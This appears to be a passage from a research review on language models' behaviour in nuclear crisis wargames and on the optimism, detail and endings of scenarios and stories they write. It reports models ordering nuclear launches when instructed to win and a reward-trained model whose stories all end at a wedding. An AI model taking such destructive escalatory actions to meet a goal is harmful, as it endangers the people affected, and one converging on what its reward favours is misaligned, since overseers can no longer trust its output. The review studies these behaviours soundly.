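The best evidence that models have dispositions is that they behave differently under the same conditions. When Alpha was certain of victory and the prompt was in English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. But GPT-5.2 almost never launched in one test and always did in another, so any disposition it has must be a rule for responding to situations. A general label such as "hawk" or "pacifist" would have predicted its behaviour badly.

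### A library of threats

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie, who studies wargames at the University of California, Berkeley, blame the models' training data. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that the classic works on nuclear strategy explore threats, commitment and resolve, while writing on how to wind down a war is scarce. Governments add to the imbalance by exaggerating in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only if adversaries believe the threats. They voice their doubts in private meetings, whose records rarely reach a training set.

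Panda and Reddie also think that this literature values victory over defeat. They ask their colleagues to write more about how a country might tolerate losing when the alternative is general nuclear war. Such writing would be relevant to the eight options that no model chose in Payne's tournament.

They offer the explanation as plausible and haven't tested it. Nobody in this debate has counted how much strategic writing is about escalation and how much is about restraint. The classics also contain arguments for restraint. Robert Jervis, one of the authors they name, explains how misperception can draw two frightened states into a war that neither wants. In one of Payne's games, Claude used this reasoning and de-escalated, but in another it described the same danger and then ordered a nuclear campaign. The model could draw on both lines of thought, so the presence of coercive writing doesn't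 by itself determine which one it follows.

Touchent came closest to testing this by changing the language of the reasoning while keeping the model, rules and goal the same. When the prompt was in English and Alpha was certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs if instructed to reason in English and 37% if instructed to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries different associations with nuclear weapons, citing the prefix *hibaku*, which marks people, pianos, streetcars and trees as survivors of the atomic bombs. The Japanese reasoning often included moral consequences that were not in the prompt.

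This supports the idea that training text matters, though Touchent could not inspect that text and made the list of moral words after reading the answers. Models were not reliably more restrained in other languages. When Alpha was certain to win, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of English runs and in every French and Portuguese run. The instruction to reason in English also had a large effect by itself, since Sonnet launched in only 40% of runs without it.

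### The goal of the game

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, suspect that the games themselves lead AI players to escalate. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, both played by AI. The players set their own aims and wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They staged some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, expecting more trouble, but the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. When League and Dawson finally told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

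On this view, a capable player escalates when its instructions leave no better way to succeed. The evidence is thin, with only a few runs of each of three set-ups, and League and Dawson don't name the models. They also note that their game, unlike Payne's, assigned no goals and let players choose their moves freely, and that they don't know which difference mattered.

The contrast with the goals in Payne's simulation is also weaker than it looks. According to Payne, the code never states the leaders' ultimate aim, but the briefings come close to stating one. In one briefing, for example, whoever holds more territory at the deadline will win an entire mining concession.

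Other results fit the idea that goals matter. GPT-5.2 rarely recommended nuclear use when nobody had told it to win, but it always launched when English prompts required it to win and launching guaranteed victory. However, the two tests differed in much more than the goal, because Touchent also removed retaliation, fixed the history and presented the decision as a board game. Goals also can't explain why GPT-5.2 always launched while Claude Opus 4.6, given the same orders in English, launched only when Alpha was losing.

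League and Dawson report one observation that supports the rival explanation. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game. It seems to have been repeating history. A model might handle a nuclear crisis in the same way, by repeating the moves that leaders make in books about such crises.

### What would separate the explanations

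League and Dawson propose an inexpensive experiment of a few hundred runs, using one scenario and a fixed version of one model. Half the games would assign the players a goal, and half would let them choose their own. Within each half, some players would write their moves freely and others would pick from a menu. If nuclear use is higher with an assigned goal, both for players who write their moves and for those who use the menu, the assigned goal is responsible. If it is higher with the menu, whether or not a goal is assigned, the menu is responsible. If it stays high in all four combinations, neither feature is the cause.

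Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers and 28 of 72 other answers, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. Only one of these 40 answers had a nuclear element. Twelve departed from the model's usual answer, eight towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. A fixed list of options may therefore make models look somewhat more aggressive than they would be in their own words, though the sample is small.

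The experiment could not separate the effect of a model's disposition from that of its training text, because both were present in every game. The two explanations also overlap, since the training text is an obvious source of a model's disposition. To separate them, researchers would need to vary the model, for instance by comparing a base model with the assistant that developers made from it. If both escalate equally, the training text is the likelier cause, but if only one does, post-training has made the difference.

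Including a goal that rewards peace would also help. A player told to end the dispute without a war, and scored on whether it did, would have a reason to make concessions. If it still never made any, the case for a deep-seated leaning would be much stronger.

None of this would show whether models escalate too much. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it, which gives the same wrong weight every time. Detecting the bias requires a comparison from outside the model, and Payne's tournament had no human players. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is a poor substitute because people also behave differently in games, and League and Dawson note that wargames give human players a strong bias towards action. To support a claim of outcome skew, human teams would need to play the same game, with the same briefings and the same rule for gaining territory.

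On the present evidence, the goals and rules probably explain much of why nuclear use is so common in some games and so rare in others, but not why models given identical instructions behave so differently, or why one model makes a different choice when it reasons in Japanese.

### From player to author

Payne's finding that models never concede comes from simulations in which they played leaders who would lose by conceding. A model writing a scenario for a planning office has no opponent and no territory to win, so it loses nothing when a character backs down, and it can make the retreat the turning point of the story.

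A model's moves are also almost no evidence of how much detail it would write, because in a game with a menu, the designer supplies the detail. Payne's option for significant concessions specifies a withdrawal of 50 kilometres behind the border, which is as concrete as most of the violent options. A model that never picks this option might still describe such a withdrawal well.

The 780,000 words of reasoning that the models wrote during the tournament are closer to scenario writing. Payne studied them for deception, forecasting and self-assessment, and did not compare how fully the models worked out war and peace. Two of the published extracts differ in detail, but Payne chose them for other reasons and they are different kinds of text. One is an operational order for nuclear strikes, in which GPT-5.2 listed troop concentrations, logistics nodes and artillery. The other is a statement of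 aims from a different game, in which GPT-5.2 wanted to avoid escalation and wrote of "keeping nuclear risks contained". A fair comparison would compare the strike plan with an equally practical plan for a ceasefire.

The dispute over the cause matters here because the explanations lead to different expectations about how models write scenarios. Panda and Reddie doubt that models can stand in for human players, but they recommend using them to write the scenarios and updates that human players receive. If they are right about the training text, a model doing that job should have plenty of material on how a crisis gets worse and little on how leaders agree terms, verify a withdrawal or defend a compromise at home. Its stories about crises would then describe escalation in more detail than resolution, a risk Panda and Reddie don't discuss. The same skew would not necessarily affect positive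 scenarios, in which people end up living markedly better, because those draw on other kinds of writing.

If League and Dawson are right, the request matters more. A model that wasn't told to win would not be especially likely to write about escalation, and a planner who asked for a settlement would get one. Counting moves cannot establish whether that settlement would be as detailed as a war.

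## Futures that language models write on request

When researchers simply asked models to describe the future, the models mostly wrote hopeful texts with little about how people would get there. Models asked for risks supplied them, in one case more than 8,000. None of eight studies of such requests published between 2023 and 2026 compares how fully a model works out good and bad scenarios, although several measure part of what that comparison would need.

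### Requests for a future of any kind

In the first months of GPT-4, Kozachek (2023) examined whether experts could tell machine-written scenarios from human ones, in *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*. Kozachek condensed 238 reports on Europe's future from public institutions into 1,080 scenarios of about one sentence each. Each kind of model then wrote another 1,080, with 30 for every combination of 12 subjects and the years 2030, 2040 and 2050.

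Forty-two experts rated a sample of 20 sentences without knowing their source. They attributed the human sentences to a machine nearly twice as often as to a person. This is weaker evidence of the models' skill than it seems, because a scenario condensed into one sentence loses most of what a human author put into it.

The published examples are more revealing than the ratings. On ecology in Europe, GPT-4 wrote that by 2030 renewable hydrogen "has become a mainstream energy carrier". By 2040 it was "a vital energy carrier", and by 2050 it was "an integral part of the global energy landscape". These descriptions are nearly interchangeable, and GPT-3.5 gave the same optimistic sentence for all three years. The models wrote these sentences within one session and could draw on their earlier answers, but nothing in the 2040 version builds on the 2030 one. GPT-4's 1,080 scenarios used 2,261 different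 words, compared with 4,002 in the human set.

These scenarios describe success in little detail, but the request accounts for some of that and perhaps for some of the optimism. Kozachek asked for a single sentence and told GPT-4 to use an "informative, goal-oriented and engaging" tone. The prompts also contained three human-written examples to imitate. In the education set, one describes students learning from the best professionals in the world and another describes easier access to university. Kozachek chose the hydrogen sentences to illustrate repetition and did not count how many scenarios were good or bad.

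In *ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku in Finland, Lantta (2025) removed most of these influences by giving ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek three bare prompts. The first was "Describe a possible future in 2050", and the other two replaced "possible" with "probable" and "preferable". After each answer, Lantta asked for another future of the same kind, up to four per conversation, because starting a new conversation each time had produced texts that were too similar. Lantta collected 108 descriptions, 36 for each prompt, of roughly 200 to 800 words each. Nearly all were bulleted lists under broad headings such as health or technology.

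Lantta found the vast majority of the models' futures very hopeful, even excessively so. In earlier research, young adults in Finland and the United States had been pessimistic about the future of the world, so the models did not simply reproduce the mood of those groups. A third of the texts were hopeful because the prompts asked for a preferable future. But most of the possible and probable futures were hopeful too, although their prompts did not call for it.

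This is one reader's judgement. Lantta was studying how the models treated religion and spirituality, noticed the optimism along the way, and gives no count of hopeful and gloomy texts. Lantta describes such a large majority that the impression that most texts were hopeful is probably right, but a planner can't work out from it whether 5% or 20% of the futures were bleak.

Asking for "probable" futures produced the most dystopias. Lantta suggests that the models picked up people's lack of confidence in the future. Extreme technology, such as space colonies, superintelligent machines and greatly extended lives, also appeared in 24 of the 36 probable futures but only 18 of the preferable ones. Lantta worries that readers who take such texts as forecasts could conclude that technology will solve climate change without their help.

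### How detailed the hopeful futures were

Many of the preferable futures depended on a change in people's values, and the models mostly did not explain how that change would happen. Lantta found one exception, in which contact with extraterrestrials triggered it.

Lantta reprints three of the 108 descriptions in full, including a darker one from ChatGPT and a brighter one from DeepSeek. ChatGPT's answer to a request for a probable future has 28 bullet points and a few figures, including warming of 3 to 4 °C and a lifespan of 120 years for people who can afford the treatment. It also includes trade-offs, such as climate engineering that prevents the worst damage but has unforeseen side effects. DeepSeek's answer to a request for a preferable future has 14 bullet points and no figures apart from the year. In it, nations "have moved beyond competition" and resources "are distributed equitably".

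This difference is only weak evidence that language models write catastrophic scenarios in more detail, because the two texts come from different models and prompts, and Lantta picked them to show the range of the material. The darker text was also the third future in its conversation, so ChatGPT may have added inequality and conflict partly to make it differ from the first two.

The dark text also lacks detail. ChatGPT writes that the upheaval came from choices people made or avoided earlier in the century, but doesn't identify any of them. Wars over water "become common", but the text gives no first war, country or year. Neither description contains a dated event between the present and 2050 or names an institution that did something. Both fall short of the detail in Shell's three-miracles scenario, which gives barrels per day and the odds of finding oil.

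Lantta's only systematic counts are weak evidence for the opposite. Each description could contain up to six themes related to religion and worldviews, among them care for nature, spiritual wellbeing and traditional culture. These themes appeared 140 times in the preferable futures, 106 times in the possible ones and 101 times in the probable ones. The evidence is weak because several of the themes are hopeful in themselves, so a happier text would score higher even if it were no more detailed, and because a theme counts once whether the model gives it a phrase or a page.

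### Tone that comes from the user

People rarely write prompts as bare as Lantta's. They mention their hopes or worries, and the answer may take on the same mood. In a conference poster, *Large Language Models Reinforce Positivity Bias Toward Personal Future in Humans*, Tai, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that 60 people showed a positive bias towards events in their own futures. In a sample of 300, answers from three language models matched the emotional tone of the prompts. Tai and colleagues conclude that conversations with a model could reinforce unrealistic optimism.

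The same matching could reinforce pessimism. Yao and colleagues found in their review that people in Western countries tend to list more bad events than good ones when they think about their country's future. An official asking about a city or a nation may therefore write a more anxious prompt than someone asking about a career, and get a more anxious scenario back. The imbalance in the scenarios would then come from the official's prompts, and switching to a different model might not correct it.

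Post-training may also limit which futures a model will describe. In *Analyzing Projection Patterns and Alignment Biases of Large Language Models*, Dubey, Arora and Kaushik (2026) gave several models the same prompt, which asked for projections of the next five years for well-known scientists, entrepreneurs, activists, politicians and athletes. They observed signs of political bias and, in the closed models, constraints that they link to alignment, the part of training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Such constraints could make a model less likely to predict disgrace for a living politician without making it less likely to predict an award. That is a guess, since the findings that Dubey and colleagues highlight concern politics and language, and they describe the work as a small pilot that should not be generalised.

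### Requests for harm

Much of the research on models as scenario writers comes from people who want to anticipate the harms of AI. They ask models for harmful scenarios, so their results don't show whether models tend to write them unprompted. The results are still useful for showing how detailed the requested scenarios are.

The largest collection comes from *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* by La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (August 2026). They took 2,078 descriptions of work tasks from an American government database of occupations. For each task, they asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for up to five risks of handing the work to an AI agent or sharing it with one. The model wrote 8,356 scenarios, about four per task. The researchers then classified a wider collection that also included a few hundred real incidents and failures. Mistaken actions by the agent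 made up 31% of this wider collection, and the gradual loss of workers' skills made up another 21%.

Forty-five workers rated 450 of the scenarios for their own occupations and gave them an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility. A language model that rated the whole set gave an average of 4.81. The workers saw only a sample, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about any study that relies on a language model's ratings alone.

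La Malfa and colleagues gave the model a framework that traces risks to the agent, its goals, its surroundings, the people working with it and the wider society. The model had to consider each level and label every scenario with the part of the system it came from. Lantta's prompts included no such framework. If an office compared risks generated this way with a success story from a one-line prompt, the risks would probably look better developed, and the framework could be the whole reason.

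Without that kind of help, models can also describe harms in little detail. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, gave models 514 descriptions of AI technologies drawn from news articles and asked for one negative impact of each. All 514 of GPT-4's answers described a negative impact, and 99% got the top rating for plausibility. But only 21% were rated sufficiently detailed, while the other 79% were rated "could explain more". For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a far smaller model, 38% were rated sufficiently detailed.

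One of the weaker answers came from a version of GPT-3 that Allaham and Diakopoulos had trained further on news. The answer was that using AI to persuade voters could reduce trust in politics and democracy, with no explanation of how. Descriptions of bad outcomes evidently aren't always detailed. The task also contributed to the low scores, because Allaham and Diakopoulos asked for a single sentence and capped answers from GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct at 25 tokens, which is usually fewer than 25 words. They did not ask for positive impacts, so there are no scores for benefits to compare.

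Their news sample also bears on the idea that models learn gloom from what people write. Of 91,930 articles about AI from 266 outlets in 30 countries, only 19% mentioned any negative impact. This coverage isn't mostly grim, though films about AI may be, and a model trained on plenty of news would have many cheerful accounts of AI to imitate. The count doesn't show whether articles that mentioned both harms and benefits described the harms more fully.

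The two assistants, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, often listed familiar harms. Economic damage such as lost jobs made up 25% of GPT-4's answers and 33% of Mistral's, compared with 10% of the impacts in the news sample. GPT-4 never mentioned accidents with self-driving cars or drones, and neither assistant mentioned the difficulty of recognising AI-generated content. Two models that Allaham and Diakopoulos had trained further on news covered all ten of their categories. A planner who asks an assistant for everything that could go wrong may therefore get a long list that leaves out whole categories of harm.

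### A harm and its remedy

In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had GPT-4 write each scenario twice. The first version was a short story set in the United States in 2029 about one harm from AI in the news media, such as polarisation or job loss. They then gave the model the text of the European Union's rule that people must be told when content comes from AI, and had it rewrite the story as if the rule were in force.

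The model managed this for 39 of the 50 harms on Barnett and colleagues' list, with three pairs of stories for each, but failed on the other 11, including discrimination. When asked for stories about physical harm, it wrote about anxiety and paranoia instead. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's efforts to prevent offensive output interfered. So post-training can narrow the range of bad futures a model writes, even when the user explicitly asks for them.

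In the United States, 234 people rated the stories on scales from 1 to 5. The original stories averaged 3.66 for severity, and adding the new law lowered that by 0.38. Plausibility started at 3.94 and barely changed. In one pair, a reader named Mary feels unable to escape a stream of one-sided political articles. In the rewritten version, labels on the AI-generated articles prompt her to look for opposing views by human authors, and the severity rating is two points lower. Most rewrites made far less difference. Severity was lower with the new law in only 40% of the comparisons, so GPT-4 did not automatically write a happy ending when the law was added.

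Some of the improvements depended on characters being very cooperative. In one original story, AI-generated news about an invented scandal forces a candidate out of an election. In the rewrite, the article carries a label and everyone listens to the fact-checkers. A careful planner would ask why people who ignored corrections before would heed them now. Answering such questions either adds detail to a success story or shows that it is implausible.

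Barnett and colleagues did not ask their raters about detail. A story in which a rule softens a harm is not a positive scenario either, because nobody in it has to end up better off than before AI arrived. Their design is still a useful model because the two stories in each pair share characters and a setting, which rules out many of the differences that spoil a comparison between Lantta's examples.

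### The Futures Wheel

The strongest sign that language models lean towards bad outcomes comes from *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026), which used a method called the Futures Wheel. Normally, a group writes a change in the middle of a page and asks what would follow from it, then what would follow from each of those consequences, usually for three rounds. The study replaced the group with copies of a language model.

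They chose four uses of AI: a chatbot companion, a talking toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that would match people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying. In their first pilot, they didn't tell the model to adopt any particular attitude, and more than 90% of the consequences it wrote in the third round were risks.

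To get a better balance, Fröhling and colleagues created six simulated participants with different attitudes to AI: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic and enthusiastic. All six were GPT-4.1 mini, each with a different word in the prompt. Over 30 runs, they produced an average of 86 consequences for the toy, of which 32 (37%) were risks, and 110 for the griefbot, of which 58 (53%) were risks.

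Those lower shares don't show that the model is balanced by default, because they depend on the attitudes assigned to the participants. The gloomier participants produced mostly risks, and the optimistic ones contributed more of the benefits. Three of the six attitudes are negative, so if every participant wrote a similar number of consequences, the attitudes alone would produce a share of roughly half. The 90% from the pilot is better evidence of what the model writes when it isn't assigned an attitude.

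Even that figure has at least three other possible sources. Fröhling and colleagues selected uses that could plausibly lead to widespread risks, and they rejected AI-powered exoskeletons for workers because the implications seemed too narrow. A griefbot is more likely to prompt worry than an exoskeleton. The wording of the third round of prompts may also have mattered. In the final version, the first two rounds ask neutrally for implications, while the third asks for consequences with a significant effect on international markets, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition comes from a European code of practice for AI, and although it never mentions harm, it lists the areas that regulators want to protect. A model trained on many documents about AI risk could easily respond to that list by describing harms.

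The method may add to the effect. Each round builds on the one before, so an early worry about lonely users can lead to a strained health service and then to social unrest. If the first steps tend slightly towards bad outcomes, three rounds could turn that into a large majority of bad endings. Fröhling and colleagues give the pilot result only for the third round, so it is unclear how early the tendency appeared.

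The risks were numerous but not especially detailed. Seven specialists reviewed those for three of the uses. They judged most to be serious and wide in scope, but set some aside as too vague or general. One said that "changes in family values" could mean almost anything, and another pointed out that data breaches can happen with any AI. The specialists then added 19 risks of their own. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone had hurt them, and whether the school or the police would ever find out. Another thought that children might grieve when a company discontinued a toy they loved. Both examples include a person, an event and a consequence, which "social cohesion collapses" lacks.

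The template used by Fröhling and colleagues partly caused this vagueness too. It required short, simple phrases and a single impact for each consequence, which left the model no room to explain who would act or when.

### Requests for benefits

None of the four tools for anticipating harm has a counterpart for benefits. La Malfa and colleagues did not ask what workers could gain from an agent, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did not ask for one good effect of each technology. Barnett and colleagues tested whether a rule reduces harm, but did not ask for a story in which news readers end up better informed than they are today. An organisation that adopted all of these tools would have thousands of bad scenarios and hardly any good ones, regardless of any bias in the models.

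The Futures Wheel study comes closest to an exception. Its software classifies every consequence as a risk, a benefit or unclear, so the model did write benefits, at least when some of the participants had optimistic attitudes. But Fröhling and colleagues were interested only in risks and dropped the rest before anyone rated them. The method is more balanced in ordinary practice. Fröhling and colleagues explain that a group may finish by asking what new risks and benefits have emerged, and a model could easily be asked the same question.

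Researchers have good reasons to concentrate on harm. Regulators require companies to look for risks but not benefits, and the people who build a product usually need little encouragement to list its advantages. But a list of advantages on a sales page doesn't describe how a town, a hospital or a profession comes to be better off. If researchers keep building frameworks, templates and rating schemes only for harm, the bad scenarios will keep improving while the good ones depend on one-line prompts.

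### Separating the model from the question

A planner who sees ten detailed disasters and ten vague successes needs to know whether to change the model or the prompt. The studies give some idea of how much each contributes. The same models wrote darker futures when Lantta changed one word in the prompt, from "possible" to "probable". Fröhling and colleagues gave one model six attitudes, and it wrote mostly about risks under some and more about benefits under others.

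The subject matters as well. The prompts, attitudes and model were the same for the toy and the griefbot, so the difference between 37% and 53% comes from the products themselves. That difference doesn't by itself show a skew, because an imitation of a dead parent may carry more risks than a toy that explains the planets, and a fair-minded group of people might arrive at similar shares.

Models also differ in how much they write when given nearly identical tasks. In the study by Allaham and Diakopoulos, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave enough detail roughly twice as often as GPT-4. In a test by Fröhling and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote roughly 122 consequences per run, compared with 81 for GPT-4.1 mini. Neither comparison shows that one model treats good outcomes differently from bad ones.

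If a model itself tends to give one kind of future more detail, the difference would have to remain when both kinds have the same subject, length, template and wording. None of the eight studies kept all of these constant. Lantta collected hopeful and gloomy futures but did not measure their detail, and never asked for an undesirable one. Allaham and Diakopoulos measured detail, but only for harms. Fröhling and colleagues had experts judge whether each risk contained enough detail to inform a decision, but did not include benefits for comparison. Barnett and colleagues had well-matched pairs but asked about severity, not detail.

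The evidence on outcomes, as opposed to detail, is mixed. Models asked about the world in 2050 mostly wrote hopeful texts, while a model asked to trace the effects of four troubling AI products mostly described risks. These results could both hold if the tone depends on the subject and wording of the prompt. The first result also fits the preference for happy endings that other researchers have found in fiction. All the models these researchers name date from before 2026, so newer ones may respond differently to the same prompts.

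A proper test of detail needs matched requests and a way to score the answers, and much of this is already available. Fröhling and colleagues have published their software, so another team could rerun it, keep the benefits it generates, and have experts rate them with the questions already used for the risks. The template would have to allow more than a short phrase for each consequence, or both the risks and the benefits would lack detail.

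## Happy endings in generated stories and simulated conversations

Language models rarely give their stories unhappy endings, and when they talk to one another they sound more cheerful and agreeable than people do. This is the strongest evidence against a general skew towards catastrophe. But it only covers endings and tone, and a story can end happily without explaining how things turned out that way.

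### Seven shapes of plot

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, compared plot summaries of real films with plots that GPT-4 wrote from the same starting points. They took 819 recent English-language films from Wikipedia and left out the best-known ones, which GPT-4 might have memorised. For each film, they gave GPT-4 the genre and disguised versions of the title and opening situation, and asked for a plot. Sixteen readers with a background in English or story analysis studied 440 of the summaries, three readers to each.

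The readers classified each plot by how the main character's fortunes changed, using seven shapes that build on a scheme by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. Three end badly: a gradual fall; a rise followed by a sharp fall; and a fall, a rise and another fall. The other four end well, including a gradual rise and "man in a hole", in which someone gets into trouble and finds a way out.

| Shape of plot | Ending | Human plots | GPT-4 plots |
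|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual fall | Bad | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, fall | Bad | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Gradual rise | Good | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The two unhappy shapes in the table account for nearly a quarter of the human plots but only 3% of GPT-4's. "Man in a hole" was the most common shape among the human plots, and GPT-4 used it more than half the time. GPT-4's plots skew towards good endings even compared with commercial films, which are not especially gloomy.

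In GPT-4's stories, the major setback and the climax also came earlier than in stories written by people, and the main characters felt better, especially in the second half.

When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a story with a particular plot shape, it produced that shape 54% of the time on average. It produced a gradual fall in only 33% of attempts, and did just as badly with one of the happy shapes, a rise and a fall followed by a large rise. It produced the other two unhappy shapes about two-thirds of the time. Tian and colleagues take the low rate for the gradual fall as a sign that GPT-4 struggles with unhappy plots, but it evidently could write an unhappy ending when asked, even though it rarely did so otherwise.

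### Whether newer models still do this

In *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, Nonaka and Perry (2025) examined about 1,000 science fiction stories by four models from 2024, two versions of GPT-4o and two of Gemini 1.5. They compared these with 168 human stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books. Their software cut each story into about 100 short passages, classified the mood of each passage as positive or negative, and linked any characters who appeared in the same passage. A link counted as +1 if the two characters' shared passages were positive on balance and −1 if they were negative.

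The links averaged −0.061 in the human stories and between 0.235 and 0.659 in the models' stories. Every link is either +1 or −1, so GPT-4o's average of 0.659 means about 83% of its links were positive, compared with about 47% in the human stories.

A link reflects the mood of a passage, which may differ from the relationship between the characters. Two friends who escape a fire together could have a negative link. The human stories are mostly old, so some of the difference may come from changes in science fiction since then. The method also doesn't measure how the stories end.

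In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They derived 10,272 writing prompts from published short stories and had five models write a story from each. A language model then answered 304 questions about every story, such as whether it had subplots. On a small sample, its answers largely matched those of two human readers.

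The main problem ended with a character's inner understanding or acceptance in 47% of the machine-written stories and 27% of the human ones. The narrator spelled out the theme in 77% of the machine-written stories and 52% of the human ones. According to *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), models are also more likely than human authors to bring a character's story to a definite conclusion.

These endings are tidy but not always happy, because a story can end with a character accepting a death. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the tidiest endings of the five models Russell and colleagues tested, yet 88% of its stories had bleak, oppressive settings.

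Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, measured a story's tension by how hard its ending is to predict. Their 100-Endings method scores the story after each sentence, starting a tenth of the way in. At each point, one model generates 100 possible endings from the text so far, and a second model checks whether the events in each ending match the rest of the real story. If 85 of the 100 don't match, the score at that point is 0.85. The story's overall score is the average of these scores.

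In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", for example, a husband walks a guest home and she invites him up to her apartment. With 91% of the text revealed, 45 of the 100 guesses were still wrong.

Stories from *The New Yorker* averaged 0.765, and stories by ten leading models averaged 0.630. The gap was much wider over the last fifth of the text, where *The New Yorker* stories averaged 0.607 and the models' stories averaged 0.215. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.137 there. GPT-5.2 scored 0.329, similar to two collections of amateur fiction (0.311 and 0.375).

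A language model does the guessing, and it may guess machine-written endings more easily because they resemble its own. Sui and colleagues checked their results with human readers, whose ratings of tension roughly followed the scores. But these readers saw only machine-written stories, so the check can't show whether the method treats human and machine writing equally.

The score doesn't measure happiness either, since a predictable tragedy would score as low as a predictable romance. None of these later studies repeats the count of happy and unhappy plots with models from 2025 or 2026. So there is good evidence that GPT-4 tended to write happy endings in 2023 and some evidence that the models of 2024 wrote in a positive tone, but the evidence about newer models mostly shows that their endings are neat and predictable.

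### Simulated conversations

Researchers also use language models to simulate groups of people, for example to study how a rumour spreads or how the public might react to an emergency. For *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) set up chatrooms where copies of a model took turns to speak, each in a different social role. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and compared almost 180,000 of the models' remarks with about 320,000 from two collections of human chats.

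The analysis covered five aspects of the conversations: the jobs that the models gave their characters, how similar successive remarks were, how long the opening topics lasted, how positive the remarks were, and which kinds of words the speakers used. The models repeated one another more than people did and stayed on the first topic longer. In one conversation about a park, every speaker kept talking about picnics and relaxing there. The models also used fewer words of disagreement and negation.

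The models' remarks were more positive than the human ones, except that OpenAI's o3 was about as positive as the people in one of the two collections. Both o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. They were less positive than the other six models. They also repeated themselves less, though still more than people did.

Bian and colleagues ran chatrooms of 2 to 32 participants with one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the conversation became steadily more positive as groups grew beyond five. They suggest that each polite remark encourages another. Similar feedback may have made the results of the Futures Wheel study more negative, because one risk could lead to another.

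The human chats came from strangers who were paid to talk in pairs. In one collection they talked about invented personalities, and in the other about assigned reading. They had little reason to quarrel, so a comparison with council meetings or family arguments might show a larger gap.

The simulated speakers also had little to quarrel about, since they had no goals and nothing to compete for. In nuclear crisis games, by contrast, models playing national leaders often escalated under rules that rewarded it. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that competition or scarce resources might change their results. A planner could not assume from these chatrooms that simulated residents would stay pleasant when deciding which streets to flood.

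When a person and a model write a story together, the model's text is only slightly more positive than the person's. In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026), the model's contributions had an average valence of 0.004 and the human contributions −0.089, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation across individual contributions. The two writers' tones tended to move together, so a person who keeps the story dark may get darker text back.

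### Whether post-training causes the pleasant tone

The usual explanation for this cheerfulness is that post-training rewards a pleasant manner, which the model then carries into fiction. Tian and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for GPT-4's happy endings, but they didn't test it.

There is good evidence that training on human ratings can make a model's language more positive. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), models with this training wrote much more positively than language models without it when the prompts concerned various races and religions. Bian and colleagues examined two large collections of rated answers of the kind developers use in post-training. In both, the answers that people or models preferred were more positive on average than the ones they rejected. Training on such material could therefore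 push a model towards a positive tone, though the comparison doesn't show how strongly.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training on human ratings, gives an extreme example. Developers rewarded a model for text that another program classed as positive, and its stories all ended at a wedding party, however they began. A comment on *rlhf does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that such a model can still vary its wording a great deal, and compares it to a chess grandmaster who has many good moves against a weak player but wins every time. A planner who gets ten differently worded scenarios from a model may therefore find that they all end the same way.

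Developers don't normally reward happiness so directly. They often use a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. According to *StoryAlign* (2026), existing reward models are noticeably worse at picking the better story when a person wrote it and a language model wrote the other, and they tend to favour the machine-written one. Training with such a reward model would reinforce whatever habits language models already have, including any tendency to write happy endings, but the test didn't separate happy stories from sad ones.

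The most direct way to test the explanation is to compare a base model with the assistant built from it. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) found that story continuations by 28 models were more predictable than human writing. Instruction-tuned models and reasoning models were more predictable than their base versions, so post-training seems to make fiction more uniform.

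Uniform writing need not be cheerful, though. Reasoning models were more predictable than base models in Sui's comparison, but less positive than other assistants in the chatrooms. If a single effect of post-training changed both tone and predictability, the two would probably change together.

Another comparison, *SoundnessBench* (2026), found almost no difference between a base model and an assistant. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 judged 327 research proposals that experts had already assessed. The base model recognised 92.5% of the sound proposals but only 19.0% of the weak ones, while the assistant recognised 92.8% and 19.2%. The optimism was therefore present before post-training. However, judging a proposal is closer to forecasting than to storytelling, so a base model could judge proposals too generously and still write stories that end badly.

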